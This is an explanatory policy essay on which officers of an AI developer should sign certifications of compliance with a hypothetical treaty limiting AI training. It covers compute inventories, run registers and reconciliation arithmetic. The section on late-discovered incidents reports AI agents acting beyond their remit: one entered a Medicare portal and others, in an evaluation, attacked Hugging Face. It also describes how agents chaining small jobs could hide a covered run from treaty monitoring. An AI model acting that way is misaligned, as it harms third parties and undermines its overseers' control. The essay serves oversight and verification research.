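# Which officers of an AI developer should sign certifications of compliance with an international AI agreement

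## What the certification says and how a treaty reaches an individual signer

Researchers have spent several years working out how states could limit the training of the most powerful AI systems by treaty and check each other's compliance. Much of this work focuses on controlling computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time, which is roughly what a leading model needs. Inspectors can count chips because they are physical objects. States would sign such a treaty, but companies hold a large share of the chips, so a government could keep its promise only if its companies told it what chips they have and what they train on them.

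The declaration is the company's statement of those facts. A certification is a second document, in which a named person, the signer, states that the declaration is true and complete and accepts a legal penalty if it is false. The signer is always a human being, not the company. The main candidates at an AI developer are the chief executive, the chair of the board, the head of compute (the officer who buys, runs or allocates the chips, whatever the title) and a treaty compliance officer, whose main job would be to make sure the developer complies with the agreement.

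No agreement limiting AI training is in force as of December 2026, so any answer about who should sign under an AI treaty rests on analogy with domestic laws and with older treaties that cover private industry. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to sign for its accounts. SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior.

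### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to keep talking. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump said at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

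On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out modest aims, saying he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA (2026) reported that the incident channel still did not work a few days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen.

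The Shenzhen talks produced little that a company could be asked to certify. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. After returning to Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no content or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China's foreign ministry spoke of an action plan for the wider relationship, also without details or dates, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens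 his hand* (2026).

Multilateral efforts are at an even earlier stage. At a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The nearest thing to a document on AI controls that named officers have signed is American and voluntary. On 29 September 2026 six companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine lists who signed: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Brockman is OpenAI's president; its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. The companies undertook to build four layers of control:

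1. internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how they behave, during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they turn up;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

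Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirement. The text says that turning the four layers into law may make sense "over time" but goes no further, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

A certification is a claim about past events that a regulator can compare with records and find false, whereas an accord of this sort is a promise about future conduct. The accord's signatures are still relevant to certification, because OpenAI sent a different officer from Google or Anthropic, and a treaty would have to specify which officer signs to get comparable signers across companies. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, less than two months after signing, so an implementing law (the national law that turns a state's treaty duty into a duty of companies and individuals)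 would also need a rule for a post that falls vacant just before a deadline.

### How the chemical and nuclear treaties reach a plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best example of how a treaty reaches an individual signer. Article VII requires each member state to ban people and companies on its territory from doing what the Convention bans the state from doing, and to make violations a crime. Congress passed the U.S. implementing law in 1998. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then wrote the detailed rules, which are in parts 710 to 722 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

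Those rules sort chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and set a quantity threshold for each. A site that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals must declare it. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, a site must declare production above 30 tonnes. The declaration identifies the site and its owner, and lists the chemicals and their amounts for the past year. For scheduled chemicals, the site also declares what it expects to do in the coming year. The Bureau collects the forms, and the US government passes the required information to the treaty's international body in The Hague, whose inspectors can visit declared sites.

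The package that a plant sends in includes a certification form. The owner, the operator or a senior management official of the facility is responsible for submitting it. The rules do not require this to be the chief executive of the parent company, and at a large chemical group the person responsible for the declaration may well work at the site.

The nuclear equivalent is the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens what a state must report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It took effect for the United States in 2009, and the Commerce Department's rules for it are in parts 781 to 786 of the same title. Companies must report uranium mining, the manufacture of listed equipment such as centrifuge components, and certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even when that research involves no nuclear material. Here too, the owner, operator or senior management official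 of the location must make the report. The United States kept the right to leave out activities of direct national security significance, and it would probably want the same right for government AI work.

An AI treaty would reach an individual signer in the same way. The treaty would bind the state, the state's implementing law would bind the developer, and an officer would sign the declaration on the developer's behalf. Neither older treaty specifies which officer signs, so each state chooses. If the United States and China chose differently under an AI treaty, chief executives might risk prison in one country and junior managers in the other.

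The analogy with chemical plants is weakest on the unit of declaration. A chemical plant is a single site that its manager can inspect in person. A large training run may use several data centres, some of them rented, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. Every site manager could then truthfully certify that nothing above the threshold had happened at their site, even though the company as a whole had exceeded it. At least part of an AI certification therefore has to come from someone who knows what the whole company is doing.

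### What a signature adds to the company's liability

The company would already be liable for a false declaration, so requiring an officer to sign it needs a separate justification. One reason is that shareholders bear a corporate fine, while the officer who decided to leave a training run out of the records may have moved to a competitor by the time a regulator discovers the omission.

The stronger reason has to do with knowledge. In a big developer the engineers who run the clusters know which chips are busy, the research leads know what each job is for, and the finance staff know which cloud contracts the company has signed. It is quite possible for all the facts to be somewhere in the building while no single person knows that the declaration is wrong. A prosecutor who must prove a deliberate lie then has nobody to charge. A signature obliges one person to put the pieces together before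 the deadline, and that person will want written assurances from the people who hold the pieces. (Such an internal signed statement by a subordinate is called a sub-certification.)

The technical means of checking compliance are not ready yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates the regulation of computations in data centres as unverifiable if states began today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use features built into chips or devices attached to them, and Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round these until research has advanced substantially. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, and need relatively little preparation. Certification is not among the six, but it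 would help with the interviews, because interviewers would know whom to question and have a written answer to test.

Certification does little to prevent cheating that the signer's own government supports. Scher and Thiergart assume that the serious attempts to evade a treaty will come from well-resourced states. The signer would be punished by the courts of his own state, and a government that wanted a training run hidden would not prosecute the officer who hid it. Certification protects a government against violations by its own companies. A foreign government benefits only to the extent that it trusts that government to enforce its law, or has inspectors who can check the result.

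### Five statements

"The declaration is true and complete" is too coarse for a signer to act on. It breaks down into five statements, which different people inside a developer are placed to know:

1. The compute inventory is complete. This is the record of all the AI chips that the developer owns or rents and of how much work they can do.
2. The run register is complete. This is the record of training runs, with the purpose of each and the operations it used.
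3. Each covered run kept within the limits. A covered run is one large enough, in total operations, to fall under the agreement.
4. No undeclared run took place.
5. The controls behind these statements work.

The statements about the register and about undeclared runs can fail in different ways. A register can contain every job that went through the company's scheduling software and still miss a run that a team carried out on chips rented through a subsidiary, or one that somebody split into pieces small enough to escape notice. The statement that no undeclared run took place is a negative claim about what happened, not just about what was recorded. Harack and colleagues count the lopsided burden of proof for negative claims among the main difficulties of AI verification.

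The verification proposals would require much the same information. Baker and colleagues say a verifier must confirm that the declared (self-reported) uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, which includes checking that models came out of the training the developer describes. The verifier must also confirm that there are no undeclared uses, by accounting for the work done in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. Scher and Thiergart would first locate chips through self-reports and physical inspection. Data centres would then keep a registry of what their chips do, let a verifier test it, and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The developer's own version is reconciliation, which checks that the work in the run register, plus all other uses, adds up to what the chips did.

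Neither Baker and colleagues' summary nor Scher and Thiergart's names an officer who would sign the self-reports. In Harack and colleagues' framework, the party that has to prove its compliance, the "Prover", is a state. Martin and Kelly (2026) say in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. An implementing law would have to specify who signs the reports.

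Reconciliation is where the five statements meet, and an invented example shows how tight the sums are. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and estimates that in practice they achieve 40 per cent of that. Over a 90-day quarter (about 7.8 million seconds) the chips perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

The run register accounts for 2.0 × 10^26 of these operations, and serving customers and other uses account for 1.0 × 10^26. About 1.1 × 10^25 is left over, less than 4 per cent of the total. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. If the treaty covers runs above the same threshold, the remainder is large enough to include a covered run, so the signer cannot rule one out from the totals alone.

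A small error in the utilisation figure makes the unexplained remainder larger. If the chips really ran at 42 per cent, it rises to about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Baker and colleagues list estimating achievable utilisation among the open research problems, so honest engineers may disagree about this figure. Omitting a site from the inventory has a similar effect. One forgotten site with 5,000 chips of the same type could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in the quarter. Scher and Thiergart give a 5,000-chip centre as an example of one that could join others in a large distributed run, and they warn that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites.

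So a signer who swears that no undeclared run took place is relying on the inventory, the register, an engineering estimate, and the controls that stop people from bypassing all three. The statement about controls is important in practice because it covers the cases that the arithmetic leaves unresolved.

### "True" and "true to my knowledge"

In the earlier example of the forgotten site, a subsidiary rented the 5,000 chips, nobody told head office, and a covered run took place on them. The signer knew none of this. Whether he has broken the law depends on a few words in the certification.

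If a certification reads "the declaration is true and complete" and the declaration contains an error, the signer has made a false statement. He therefore bears the risk of every error in the company, including those nobody could have found. Wording such as "true to my knowledge" protects him if he didn't know about the error, but it also gives the one person whose job is to find out an incentive to know less.

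The middle wording, "true to my knowledge after reasonable inquiry", adds a duty to investigate. The US federal rules on operating permits for air pollution use a version of it, requiring a responsible official to certify on "information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry". Under this wording, a dispute is about what the signer did rather than what he knew, such as whether he asked the subsidiaries for their cloud contracts or compared the chip count with the invoices and power bills. He has a defence if he made these checks and someone lied to him, but not if he signed without checking.

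The wording of the certification has a limited effect on a signer's risk of prison. The general federal offence of making false statements to the government applies only to a person who acts knowingly and wilfully, so an honest mistake is not a crime under it, even if the certification says "true" without qualification. Unqualified wording mainly exposes the signer to civil penalties and dismissal, or to prosecution for a special offence if the implementing law creates one.

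The five statements do not all need the same wording. A developer can count its own chips and measure its own declared runs, so there is a fair case for requiring unqualified statements about both, perhaps with a stated margin for measurement error. Nobody can be as certain that no undeclared run took place anywhere in a company with thousands of staff, so a signer who swears to it without qualification is guessing or has misunderstood the statement. The qualified form is the honest one for that statement, provided the law specifies what the inquiry must include. The company can remain liable if any part of the declaration is false, whatever the signer knew, so that the signer's qualification does not excuse the company.

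### Four tests for a signer

What the signature is meant to do suggests how to compare the candidates.

The first criterion for choosing a signer is knowledge of the facts, because the certification is a factual claim. No officer will have seen every chip, but the signer should be able to spot a wrong number in the declaration, or at least know whom to ask and be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

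Authority matters because a signer who finds a problem should be able to act on it before the deadline, for example by stopping a run, ordering a recount of the chips or making a subsidiary open its contracts. An officer without this authority can still refuse to sign, which has some value, but the outcome then depends on how others respond.

Independence from pressure to sign depends on what the officer would lose by refusing. An officer has a reason to accept a weak explanation for a gap in the reconciliation if their bonus depends on the next model's release date, or if their boss can dismiss them without telling anyone why. The relevant factors are therefore pay, reporting lines and protection against dismissal.

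Personal exposure is the extent to which the penalty would fall on the signer himself. A fine has little effect on him if the company reimburses it or an insurer pays it, and a prison term has little effect if no court can impose it because he lives in another country. Exposure can also be too great for the post, because capable people will turn down a mid-level manager's job if it carries the risk of prison for errors they would have no means to prevent.

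The manager of a chemical plant knows the plant well and has considerable authority over it, but depends on the company for his job. An AI developer has no obvious counterpart. The people who know the chips and the runs in detail tend to work several levels below those who can order a run to stop, and an officer whom the company shields from commercial pressure may therefore be far removed from both groups.

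## Who knows about training runs and who controls compute

A large training run lasts for months. Mostly different people propose it, find chips for it, keep it going and test the finished model, and they keep different records. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has described in interviews how the first steps work at his company. The later steps are much the same at any company that trains on tens of thousands of chips.

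### From proposal to release

A training run begins as a proposal from a research group, usually with results from small experiments that help predict how a full-size model would perform. Few people outside research read the planning documents and test results that make up the record at this stage. Not every proposal comes from senior managers. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), an interview with Latent Space, Chen said some core parts of OpenAI's research plan began with a single researcher's conviction and that nobody had been trying to steer them.

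Chen said in late 2025 that he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, rank the company's projects and assign chips to them. The two also discussed how they set priorities for compute in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), a conversation with the investors Anjney Midha and Sarah Wang. When the Latent Space interviewer suggested that OpenAI goes through about 300 projects every month or two, Chen did not correct him. Chen said that each research organisation has three to five large bets, which receive big blocks of compute. He said managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can assign to projects they believe in or use to "fudge with the allocations that we prescribe".

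A compute allocation is only a plan. If managers can move chips between projects afterwards, a signer who copied the allocation sheet into a declaration could misreport how the developer used its chips that quarter.

Cluster engineers then use the allocation to reserve particular chips in a particular data centre for set dates. They record the reservation in the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which machines. Infrastructure staff can see the reservation, but they may know the project only by a code name. They can tell that 30,000 chips are busy until March without knowing whether the job is a new model or a long series of experiments.

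At launch, the run's technical lead writes a configuration file that sets the size of the model and the amount of data. From these two numbers anyone can estimate how many operations the run will need, using a standard rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For designs that use only part of the model at a time, only the parameters active for each token count. Training a model with a trillion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.0 × 10^26 operations. If that is the treaty's threshold, the run's lead can know on the first day that the run will be covered, months before a declaration is due. The head of compute could know just as early, but only if someone sends him the file.

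Pre-training comes next. The model learns to predict text, and engineers take turns to watch the run and restart it after hardware failures. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) shows what this does to the records. Over 54 days of pre-training on up to 16,384 chips, Meta's engineers counted 466 interruptions. The scheduler's log of such a run can contain hundreds of separate jobs, and somebody who understands the project has to group them before they appear in the run register as one run. (Meta also reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, so the 40 per cent in the earlier reconciliation example is realistic.)

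In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives scores for its attempts, and learns to produce more of what scored well. Chen said that OpenAI has separate organisations for pre-training, for reinforcement learning, and for alignment and post-training, the work that shapes how a finished model behaves. Suppose that pre-training uses 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning on the same model uses another 4 × 10^25. Each group's manager can truthfully report a total below 10^26, although the combined total is 1.1 × 10^26. If the treaty counts both as one run, somebody above both groups has to add the totals.

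Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from use. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts the model learns from, which can look on a usage log like a model answering customers. An engineer who sorts the log by type of workload could mistakenly label a large part of a covered run as "serving".

Evaluators then test what the model can do and how it might cause harm. Chen favours separating the people who create evaluations from those who optimise the model, which would give a developer a second group with first-hand knowledge of the model. The evaluators' reports are likely to reach safety staff and senior executives. But evaluators can do their work without knowing how many operations the training took, so a signer cannot get that number from them.

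The chief executive or a group of senior officers decides whether to release the model, and the public learns about it from the documents that come with it. Top management knows this stage best, but it is a poor basis for a certification because training may have ended months earlier. A run that failed, or whose model the company kept for its own use, never reaches release, even though it may have used enough operations to be a covered run.

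### How visible a covered run is

Larkfield is an invented developer with the same 100,000 chips as in the earlier reconciliation example, and so the same capacity of about 3.1 × 10^26 operations a quarter. A run of 10^26 operations would take about a third of that. The time it needs depends on how many of Larkfield's chips work on it:

| Chips on the run | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
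|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (all) | 3 days | 29 days |
| 33,000 | 9 days | 88 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 2,000 | 145 days | about 4 years |

At a threshold of 10^26, Larkfield's senior managers would almost certainly know about a covered run, because it would use a third of the company's chips for nearly the whole quarter. The chief executive would hear about it at least from the people whose projects had lost chips.

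A manager could carry out a run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, using only a flexible pool of chips. Chen did not say how big those pools are at OpenAI. Suppose that Larkfield sets aside 10,000 chips, a tenth of its total, and divides them equally among five managers. Each manager's 2,000 chips can perform about 6.2 × 10^24 operations in a quarter, which is below the threshold. A single run using all 2,000 would pass the threshold after 145 days, in the second quarter, even though it used fewer than 10^25 operations in each quarter. The run register therefore needs a cumulative total for each run that carries over from one declaration to the next.

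Faster chips would also let the manager reach the threshold sooner with a pool of the same size. If the chips were five times as fast, it would take only 29 days. If a treaty kept its threshold fixed as chips improved, control over covered runs would therefore pass to more junior staff over time, further from the officers most likely to sign.

### Separate managers for research and chips

OpenAI divides the work of buying, operating and allocating chips, which a single head of compute could do. Chen decides how much compute research projects get, while a separate organisation finds and runs the capacity. *Sachin Katti*, by Bass and Ghaffary, described this second job in March 2026, when Katti held it. He looked for data-centre space, lined up supplies of chips and memory, and oversaw the industrial partnerships, engineering, delivery and operations teams. He reported to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's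 president.

Katti has since left the post and set 15 November 2026 as his last day. OpenAI chose Uday Ruddarraju to succeed him and report to Brockman, according to India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026). Ruddarraju had been chief technology officer for compute only since July. He told Bloomberg he would now have to spend more time on the commercial side, according to Mint's *Who is Uday Ruddarraju?*. Chris Malone, who helped oversee the data-centre expansion, left in August, and Peter Hoeschele, an important figure in the Stargate data-centre project, moved to Meta earlier in the year with two colleagues.

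This turnover would complicate certification. If OpenAI had to certify a compute inventory for all of 2026, the officer in charge at the end of December, Ruddarraju, would have held the post for about six weeks. He would know the engineering from his previous job but probably less about the contracts Katti negotiated, and a forgotten lease is one of the likelier causes of an inventory error. Katti was due to stay on as an adviser, so in this case Ruddarraju could ask him.

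Brockman has responsibilities well beyond compute. He runs day-to-day operations while Sam Altman remains chief executive, according to reporting by The Verge cited in *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026). Brockman also leads the applied organisation. When OpenAI broke up its robotics team, it moved robotics research under Chen and the applied robotics and hardware work under Brockman (Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*). A robot model that both groups train would leave records in two parts of the company. Altman is above both men, but people who report to Chen and Brockman have the detailed knowledge.

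Anthropic similarly separates chips from research, but co-founders hold the roles on both sides. Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, oversees the infrastructure for training models, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, works on technical research, model evaluation and risk reduction, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026). The same article describes Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as responsible for preparing ever larger models. Brown would be the natural source for the inventory, and Kaplan or McCandlish for the register.

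Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks about compute mainly as a question of how much to buy. At an investor event in November 2026, he called it "the deepest business dilemma that the company faces" (Ghaffary and Forgash 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma*). The company has to estimate its needs a year or two ahead. If it buys too little, it cannot serve customers or develop new technology, and if it buys too much, it can overextend itself financially. A chief executive who thinks about compute this way will know the total capacity and the biggest contracts, and would probably notice if a declaration left out a tenth of the chips, but has much less reason to know what a particular cluster did in a particular week.

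Anthropic's board chair is unusually involved in running the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, lists Daniela Amodei as both president and chair of the board. As an executive, she can ask Brown for his records more easily than a chair from outside the company could. Chairs at other developers may not know as much.

In December 2025 Google made Amin Vahdat its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, but a different unit, Google DeepMind, trains the Gemini models. Google's chips also run its search and advertising products and the workloads of cloud customers, some of whom train their own models. Vahdat's side of the company is well placed to count the chips, but it would need DeepMind to explain its training runs and may know little about what cloud customers are training.

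Meta has divided even the infrastructure work. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute in January 2026, he put Santosh Janardhan in charge of building and operating the data centres and Daniel Gross in charge of long-term capacity and supplier deals. A separate laboratory trains Meta's models. Janardhan would therefore know which chips are running, and Gross would know which ones Meta has on order. A declaration of present and planned capacity, like the forecasts that chemical plants make, would need both of them.

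DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, has been much less formal. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that any employee with an idea could use the training cluster's chips without approval. Liang also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's early chips, so he knew more about both the finances and the hardware than most chief executives. But a company that does not require approval for jobs has no approval records from which to build a register. It would have to use the scheduler's logs and ask researchers afterwards what their jobs were for. DeepSeek may have changed its practice as it grew, but an implementing law should not assume that every developer has an approval procedure to inspect.

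### Chips that belong to somebody else

The chips a developer owns are the easiest to inventory, because someone at the company paid for them and someone installed them. But Anthropic gets much of its compute from other companies. It uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its main cloud suppliers, and between May and October 2026 it made a series of deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic's own software, which the prospectus calls a "proprietary orchestration layer", assigns work to the different suppliers' chips, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD.

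No single supplier's records would cover all of Anthropic's training. The engineers who run the orchestration software may have the best overview of the company's workloads, but their logs would miss any job that a team started directly on a cloud account. Each type of chip also performs a different number of operations per second, so an engineer has to convert chip-hours into operations separately for each type before adding them up.

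The SpaceX deals show that the owner of the chips can be a competitor of the company training on them. SpaceX develops language models that compete with Anthropic's, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in a report on a deal worth $1.25 billion a month, and it now owns xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. An officer of SpaceX could certify that a cluster exists and was busy all quarter, but he would not ordinarily know what Anthropic was training on it, and Anthropic would not want him to. Both companies would list the same chips in their compute inventories, SpaceX as owner and Anthropic as tenant. If each assumed that the other was declaring the work, a covered run could go undeclared even though both had reported honestly.

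Renting compute also creates evidence. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements, as Forlini reported. A regulator could use that insight by comparing the developer's declaration with the supplier's invoices. The invoices would also help an honest signer, because a colleague would find them harder to alter than an internal spreadsheet.

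Contracts do not show how many chips a developer has on a given date. Some of the capacity in Anthropic's October filing will start only between 2028 and 2031. Ghaffary and Forgash reported that its total commitments had risen to nearly $901 billion by mid-November, most of it for computing power and chips. The finance department knows what the company has promised to pay for, but the infrastructure team must confirm what has arrived and works. Even in the data centres that Anthropic is setting up for itself, outside partners secure the buildings and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the compute from them. An accurate count therefore depends on delivery records from outside the company.

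OpenAI's inventory would be no simpler. Bass and Ghaffary reported that its computing capacity more than tripled in 2025, to about 1.9 gigawatts, and that it was working with partners on data centres in several US states, Europe, the Middle East and South America. Capacity that triples in a year grows by about 30 per cent a quarter on average, so a count from the start of a quarter is badly out of date by the end.

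### What companies found out late

Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show that a company can take weeks to learn what its systems have done. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August. If OpenAI had had to file a declaration for April to June within 30 days of the quarter's end, an officer would have signed it before management knew what had happened.

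In the second incident, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July, four days after the attack became public, that agents running in one of its own evaluations had probably carried it out.

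The two incidents are weaker evidence about certification than they may seem, because neither was a hidden training run. Entering a website takes very few operations, while a covered run at the 10^26 threshold takes a third of the computing Larkfield can do in a quarter. An officer can see that the chips are busy without reading an agent's log, so a developer that missed an agent entering a website could well notice a covered run.

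The incidents are more direct evidence of whether controls work. In both cases a legitimate job did something its owners had not intended, and the job's label in a register would not have revealed it. A signer who reads "evaluation" in a register learns what someone meant the job to do, but the job may have done more if agents can start jobs of their own. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in the first risk factor of its prospectus, writing that its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

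There are too many agents for manual checks to be practical. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on a single internal platform. According to Mint, Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. People cannot read code 45 times as fast, so they must be checking much of it in some other way or not at all.

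Anthropic does not necessarily have 30,000 training runs, because most agents write code, read documents or analyse data, which counts as using a model. But suppose Larkfield had 30,000 agents and each started one small training job a day. Larkfield would then start 2.7 million jobs a quarter. If together they used a tenth of its capacity, the average job would take about 1.1 × 10^19 operations, roughly a nine-millionth of a 10^26 threshold. No officer could know about every one of these jobs, and a treaty would not need officers to do so.

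Small jobs become a problem when they build on one another. An agent could train a model for a day, save it, and leave the saved copy for the next job to continue. After enough rounds, the model would have had as much training as a single large run provides. A list of jobs in order of size would not show this. The register would have to record which saved model each job started from, so that software can add up each model's total training. It would also have to name a person responsible for each agent that can start jobs, so that the signer has someone to question about its jobs.

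Agents may also make an undeclared run easier to keep secret. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A large run now needs researchers, cluster engineers and people on call at night, and any of them might report it. If agents did most of this work, a dishonest manager would need fewer people to stay silent. Physical measurements would then matter more. Baker and colleagues discuss power meters and other sensors that could help with reconciliation, though these are not ready yet. But a developer's infrastructure team already has electricity readings for the sites it runs, and a signer could ask for them today.

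### Who could know each statement

The five statements in a certification draw on different parts of this knowledge. Run leads and cluster engineers know individual runs and machines best, but they are too junior to answer for the whole company. The table compares the more senior candidates and the head of research, who at OpenAI and Anthropic knows more about the purpose of runs than the head of compute does. The entries for a treaty compliance officer are hypothetical, because the post would exist only under an agreement, and they assume the company gives the officer full access to its records.

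| Statement | Head of compute | Head of research | Treaty compliance officer | Chief executive | Board chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compute inventory is complete | Directly for most sites; needs finance and subsidiaries for other rented chips | Only the share that research uses | By comparing contracts, deliveries and site counts | Total capacity and the largest deals | The largest deals, from board papers |
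| The run register is complete | Knows which jobs ran, often without their purpose | Knows the large runs; relies on managers for their flexible pools | By comparing the register with scheduler logs | The few largest runs | The few largest runs, from reports |
| Each covered run kept within the limits | Knows the operations used | Knows the design, and can add up training across research groups | By checking run records | From reports | From reports |
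| No undeclared run took place | By inference from unexplained chip use | By asking managers; cannot see chips outside research | By inference from the full reconciliation | From others' assurances | From others' assurances |
| The controls work | Knows those on access to clusters | Knows those on project approval | Directly, if the officer tests them | From audits and incident reports | From audits, if they go to the board |

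## The chief executive as signer

A chief executive usually knows firsthand about the biggest compute deals and the few largest training runs, and relies on other people's reports for everything else in a declaration. The argument for requiring the chief executive to sign anyway is based on the authority of the position.

Suppose that ten days before a deadline, Larkfield's staff cannot match a 33,000-chip job to any entry in the run register. Halting the job for five days while engineers identify it would leave the chips idle, at a cost of about $12 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour. The head of research will not want to lose the time, and the head of compute may lack the power to overrule him, but the chief executive can order the halt that afternoon.

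The chief executive also decides how much the company spends on controls. Software that traces every saved model back through the jobs that produced it costs money, and building it takes people who could be working on the next model. An officer who must answer personally for the declaration has a reason to pay for it. The chief executive can also make the research and infrastructure staff reconcile their records, which neither group can order the other to do.

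A head of compute charged over a false certification can say, perhaps truthfully, that the chief executive told him to leave a cluster out. A chief executive would find it harder to blame a superior, because only the board is above him and boards rarely give instructions about individual clusters. New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms and the Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement with Facebook both call for the top executive's signature.

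The chief executive's signature would probably put a well-known name on the declaration without adding a check, because he is unlikely to know much about the figures behind it. In a big company, lawyers would summarise the reconciliation in a page or two, and he might read the summary between meetings or not at all. If it gives the chips' utilisation as 40 per cent, he probably won't know that some engineers argued for 42, or that their figure would more than double the unexplained remainder.

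The chief executive also faces commercial pressure, because his reputation and the value of his shares depend heavily on the company's next model. Staff who know what he wants to hear may soften the compliance summary before it reaches him.

### Sarbanes-Oxley sections 302 and 906

American chief executives have had to sign for facts that other people gathered since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 302, as set out in the U.S. Code (2010), covers every annual and quarterly report of a listed company. The principal executive officer and the principal financial officer each certify that:

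1. they have reviewed the report;
2. as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of an important fact and omits nothing that would make it misleading;
3. as far as they know, the accounts fairly present the company's financial condition and results;
4. they are responsible for the internal controls, designed them so that important information reaches them, and evaluated them within the 90 days before the report;
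5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls;
6. they have stated in the report whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

Only the second and third statements are limited to what the officer knows. The others concern his own conduct, so he can hardly claim not to know whether they are true. A chief executive who signs the report without reading it has made a false statement even if every number in it is right. An AI law could likewise require him to certify that he personally reviewed the reconciliation.

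Whoever is chief executive when the company files the report must sign the certification, under the current Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A chief executive who started last week therefore signs for a quarter he did not manage. That is hard on him, but a resignation just before the deadline does not leave the company without a signer.

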